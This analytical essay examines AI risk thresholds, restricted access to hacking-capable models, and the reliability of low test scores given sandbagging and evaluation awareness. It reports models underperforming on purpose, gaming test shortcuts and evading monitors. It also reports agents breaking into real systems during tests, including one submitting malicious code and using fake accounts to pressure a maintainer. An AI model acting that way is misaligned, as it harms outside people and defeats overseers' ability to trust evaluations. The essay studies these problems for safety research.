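Since the two models have the same abilities, a capability test can't distinguish them, and the difference in risk comes entirely from access. The burden on ordinary users seems bearable. Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions. Suppose one session in 10,000 belongs to an attacker (an invented figure) and the safeguards trigger in 5 percent of all sessions, including every attacker's. Then only one triggered session in 500 is malicious. That error rate would be too high for banning people, but in most of the other 499 sessions the user just gets an answer from a slightly older model.

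OpenAI does have a threshold, but its response was similar. Axios reports that it too gives unrestricted access to its most cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, governments and companies. It released Astra after placing it at the Critical level. Neither company treated dangerous hacking ability as a reason to withhold a model permanently. The practical difference is that OpenAI had committed in advance to take some action, whereas Anthropic could have released Mythos to everyone without breaking its own scaling policy. Anthropic deserves credit for restricting Mythos, but that decision gives no assurance that it will restrict the next model.

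Restricted access also has limits, because it mainly delays attackers, and how much the delay helps depends on how quickly maintainers fix flaws. Suppose defenders with early access find 5,000 serious flaws, and an equally capable open model appears six months later (these figures are also invented). If maintainers fix 300 flaws a month, 3,200 will still be open when attackers get the same ability, whereas at 1,000 a month they would finish a month early. A company that wants the delay to be useful should probably put as much effort into helping maintainers write and distribute patches as into finding more flaws.

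Someone also has to choose who counts as a defender. Glasswing's first partners included large technology, cloud, security and financial firms, which already had some of the best security teams. A small company or a volunteer maintainer may need the help more and find it harder to prove they deserve it. Anthropic also found that the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones work less well than before, which makes the choice more difficult.

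People without approval can also get access to restricted models. ai.rud.is recounts that in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave them about two weeks' access to several Claude models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. The British report describes another leak, in which access was resold, but does not show that any of it involved a restricted model. Companies can look for misuse among approved customers, but single requests often appear harmless, and only a series of them reveals an attack. Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which some customers will dislike. ai.rud.is adds that each legitimate route a company closes makes stealing the model's weights more attractive, and Anthropic doesn't claim to be able to stop a determined state.

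None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese company Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent. The removal therefore took away 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The rest of the gain probably came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which a company can't remove without spoiling the product.

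Removing hacking ability also weakens the model for defenders, who download the same version of Kimi as attackers. If a hacking threshold lay between 33 and 81 percent on that test, Moonshot would have crossed it even after the removal. It published the weights in November and cannot check who uses them or take them back. For a developer of open models, a binding threshold would have to apply to the decision to publish at all, which is close to the ban that the dual-use argument rightly objects to.

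## Whether a threshold can rest on tests that a model may recognise or underperform on

A dangerous model can score below a threshold. A company that publishes a model's weights needs to be right about any low score it relied on. Companies that keep their weights private also depend on low scores, because a score below the threshold is usually what lets them release a model without extra safeguards.

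### Three reasons for a misleadingly low score

Elicitation may be weak because the testers used poor tools, wrote unclear instructions or ran out of time. This may be getting more common. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get far less time to study models before release.

Sandbagging is harder to fix. A model may underperform on a test because someone instructed it to or because of something it learned in training. A better test may not help, since the model can underperform on that too.

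A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, without hiding any ability. It may be more careful than usual, or it may do badly because it guesses wrongly what the test is for.

The last two causes overlap, since a model that holds back only in tests must first recognize them. OpenAI's definition of sandbagging covers both. Separating all three causes is still useful because they need different remedies.

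| Cause | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | An agent fails because its software tools are poor | More time, better tools, more skilled testers |
| Sandbagging | A model gives an answer it could have improved | Methods that detect or overcome holding back |
| Recognizing a test | A model avoids a shortcut it would take in ordinary work | Comparing its behaviour in tests and in real use |

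### What a low score is worth

A high test score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score shows that it lacks the ability only if it performed as well as it could. Similarly, someone who plays a difficult piano piece badly may be unable to play it, or may not have tried.

There are exceptions in which a model scores too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases the model recognised the test and obtained its answers, so its score overstated its research skill, though obtaining the answers demonstrated another ability that is arguably more worrying.

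A calculation with invented figures shows how much a low score depends on the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and a harmless model always scores low. Let m be the miss rate, the chance that a dangerous model also scores low. After a low score, the chance that the model is dangerous is

0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8).

| Miss rate (m) | Chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous |
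|---|---|
| 5% | about 1% |
| 50% | about 11% |
| 100% | 20% |

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous. If the test missed 5 percent of those, 10 dangerous models would score low alongside the 800 harmless ones, making up about 1 percent of the low scorers. If it missed 50 percent, 100 dangerous models would score low, making up about 11 percent. The developer cannot tell from a low score which miss rate applies.

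Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. If five independent tests each miss half of the dangerous models, only about 3 percent of those models pass all five, and a model that passes them all has less than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. But if a model recognizes all five tests and holds back on all of them, the chance stays at 11 percent, so many reassuring results may be worth little more than one.

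### How often models suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

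Anthropic has said that Mythos 5.2's real-world behaviour is harder to predict because the model more often suspects it is being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

That is true if the model suspects a test more often during tests than in ordinary use, and the suspicion changes its behaviour. A model that always suspected a test would be fairly predictable, because it would behave the same way in tests and in ordinary use. The 96 percent figure alone doesn't establish either condition, since a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it.

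Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The objection is fair, because there is no need to worry if awareness made the model slightly more polite in those transcripts, but the safety results are close to worthless if it stopped the model from sabotaging something.

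Two experiments from November roughly indicate the size and direction of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 is the public version of Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

| Model | Took the shortcut, no added line | Took the shortcut, with the line |
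|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated almost nine-tenths less than the older one with the warning (right-hand column), but about four-tenths less without it. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would therefore overestimate how much cheating had fallen without the warning. This was a quick test on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

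In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. Telling it the wrong objective changed the rate in the opposite direction.

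The two results are compatible, because peralice's added line also revealed what the benchmark measured. Together they suggest that a model's guess about the purpose of a test affects its behaviour more than whether it recognises the test. They also suggest that a developer cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that every model behaves worse in real use.

### Ability and inclination

Evaluation awareness threatens evidence about propensity (what a model is inclined to do) more directly than evidence about capability. A model that recognizes a biology exam and answers it correctly has still shown that it knows the biology. Recognizing the exam spoils the result only if the model also holds back. But a test of whether a model cheats when it thinks nobody is checking doesn't work if the model thinks it is being checked.

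The thresholds for biological weapons and hacking mainly concern what a model can do, so the 96 percent figure is not a reason to abandon them. The figure matters more for loss of control, where a developer may want to argue that a model could do harm but would not.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold partly avoids the problem because it depends partly on how much access AI systems have, and a model cannot make its access look smaller by underperforming on tests. The problem returns at the next step, when the company has to argue that the systems won't commit sabotage, because it may need evidence about their propensities.

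In its provisional tiers for loss of control, OpenAI treats the ability to hide as a danger in itself. Its example for the lowest tier is a model that may subtly underperform when instructed to. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods.

To test for this ability, testers can instruct a model to underperform and see whether their colleagues notice, which is roughly how OpenAI learned that Astra could evade its monitors. If the model succeeds, it has the ability, and a framework could then rule out its low scores as proof of safety. If it fails, that is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it could have held back on this test too.

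### When models acted on real systems

People usually worry that a model will recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use. In several incidents in 2026, models dealing with real systems behaved as if they were in a test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Its staff had also believed the tests were isolated. They found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and with them the fourth case. A wider search of about 481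 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Being told that it is in a simulation partly excuses a model's behaviour. That excuse is weaker in AISI's own incident in July, because AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

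In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the attack rate. Mistaking reality for a test therefore can't fully explain what the model did.

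The agents' recognition that they were being tested may have contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the main motive of OpenAI's agents seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. An agent that didn't know it was being evaluated would have had no reason to look for a scoring system.

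Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because the incidents show that a model's reasoning can also mention a simulation when it is dealing with real people. A threshold based on propensity could therefore give full weight to bad behaviour but less weight to good behaviour from a model that suspects a test.

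That rule would make it harder for developers to show improvement. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains it, the newer models may be no safer in real use.

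The incidents affected official judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the company's higher estimate of misalignment risk to increased uncertainty after the incidents. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It was able to resume most of its testing by October 1, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI had allowed internet access so that the model would have the same tools as an attacker. Restricting that access makes the tests safer, but it probably also weakens elicitation and gives models another clue that they are being tested.

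### What the frameworks prescribe

OpenAI studies sandbagging as one of its Research Categories. Under its framework, testers can either use an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or adopt a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without sandbagging.

Suppose a score of 60 signals concern and a model scores 45 (both figures are invented). If testers think sandbagging could hide up to 20 points, the upper bound is 65 and the model counts as crossing the threshold. If they think it could hide at most 10 points, the upper bound is 55 and the model stays below the threshold. This trigger is usable as long as somebody can justify the estimate of hidden points, but OpenAI does not specify how to calculate it. If a model could hide any amount of ability, the only safe upper bound would be a perfect score, and every model would cross the threshold.

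Under OpenAI's rule, any one-off test result is a lower bound, so the model's true capability may be higher by an unknown amount. Such a result can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not that it hasn't. OpenAI nevertheless lets its Safety Advisory Group conclude that a model lacks High capability when its automated test scores stay below preset levels, which treats a lower bound as an upper one. The company promises to account for uncertainty and include appropriate safety margins, but doesn't specify their size. Its practice of treating a model as over the threshold when it can't rule this out is a stronger protection, provided that OpenAI doubts low scores from any model known to be able to underperform undetected.

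Once a model passes the automated-research threshold, Anthropic asks for a better argument instead of an adjusted score. By then, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be good at deception. Anthropic therefore recommends "very high evidentiary standards", including careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. This is only an industry-wide recommendation, but the situation it covers is no longer hypothetical, because Anthropic has announced that it met the threshold.

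The standard is appropriate but not yet usable as a trigger. Two reviewers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the evidence was good enough. The policy also sets no automatic consequence for failing to meet the standard, except where Anthropic's conditional promise to delay applies. The standard would become a trigger if a developer had to treat a model as dangerous whenever an independent reviewer found the evidence inadequate. Such a rule would need, among other things, reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead, and Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to have that knowledge.

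For the sabotage threshold, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendation but won't guarantee it, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". This is candid, but it leaves readers with the least assurance if models can manipulate tests, which is when they would need it most.

### What could make a low score credible again

The most direct remedy is to measure how often testers miss a model that is hiding an ability. Researchers can train some models to hide a known ability, mix them with ordinary models, and count how many the testers catch. In December 2025, AISI announced the results of a similar exercise, an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

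In the earlier calculation, a chance of danger below 2 percent after a low score would require a miss rate under about 8 percent. If the testers caught all of 36 planted models, they could be 95 percent confident that their miss rate for models of the same kind was below that figure. A framework could require this result before accepting low scores. However, the result may not hold for a model that learned to hold back during ordinary training, which may be harder to catch than one that researchers trained to do it. Testing 36 variations on one method of hiding would also provide much less evidence than testing 36 different methods.

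Evidence from outside the tests can also help, because it is less likely to be wrong for the same reason as the tests. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests itself, with access to the model's written reasoning for ten business days. If a model held back on tests but worked at full strength for Anthropic's engineers, these sources would probably conflict.

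METR needed other evidence partly because its own tests were too easy. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from them. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought full automation of AI research unlikely.

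Much of this extra evidence comes from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summaries. The method also suits some domains better than others. Anthropic's engineers use its models for programming every day, so they have a good chance of noticing an ability that the tests missed. Nobody at the company makes biological weapons, so a low score in that domain can't be checked against everyday use.

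Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal a plan to underperform, but this is becoming less reliable. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in AISI's tests without writing down any working. The hardest problems it solved this way would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest solved by the best model tested earlier. As models become able to work out more without writing it down, the absence of such a plan from their written reasoning becomes weaker evidence that they are not deliberately underperforming.

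For propensity, the best check is to compare test results with the model's behaviour in real use, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between them directly. A company can do this only once people are using the model, which is too late for a threshold meant to apply before release. It could correct a new model's results using the gap it measured for the previous one. However, in peralice's small experiment, the added line changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate by four percentage points and Fable 5.2's by 27, so a correction based on Fable 5.1 would have missed most of the effect in Fable 5.2.
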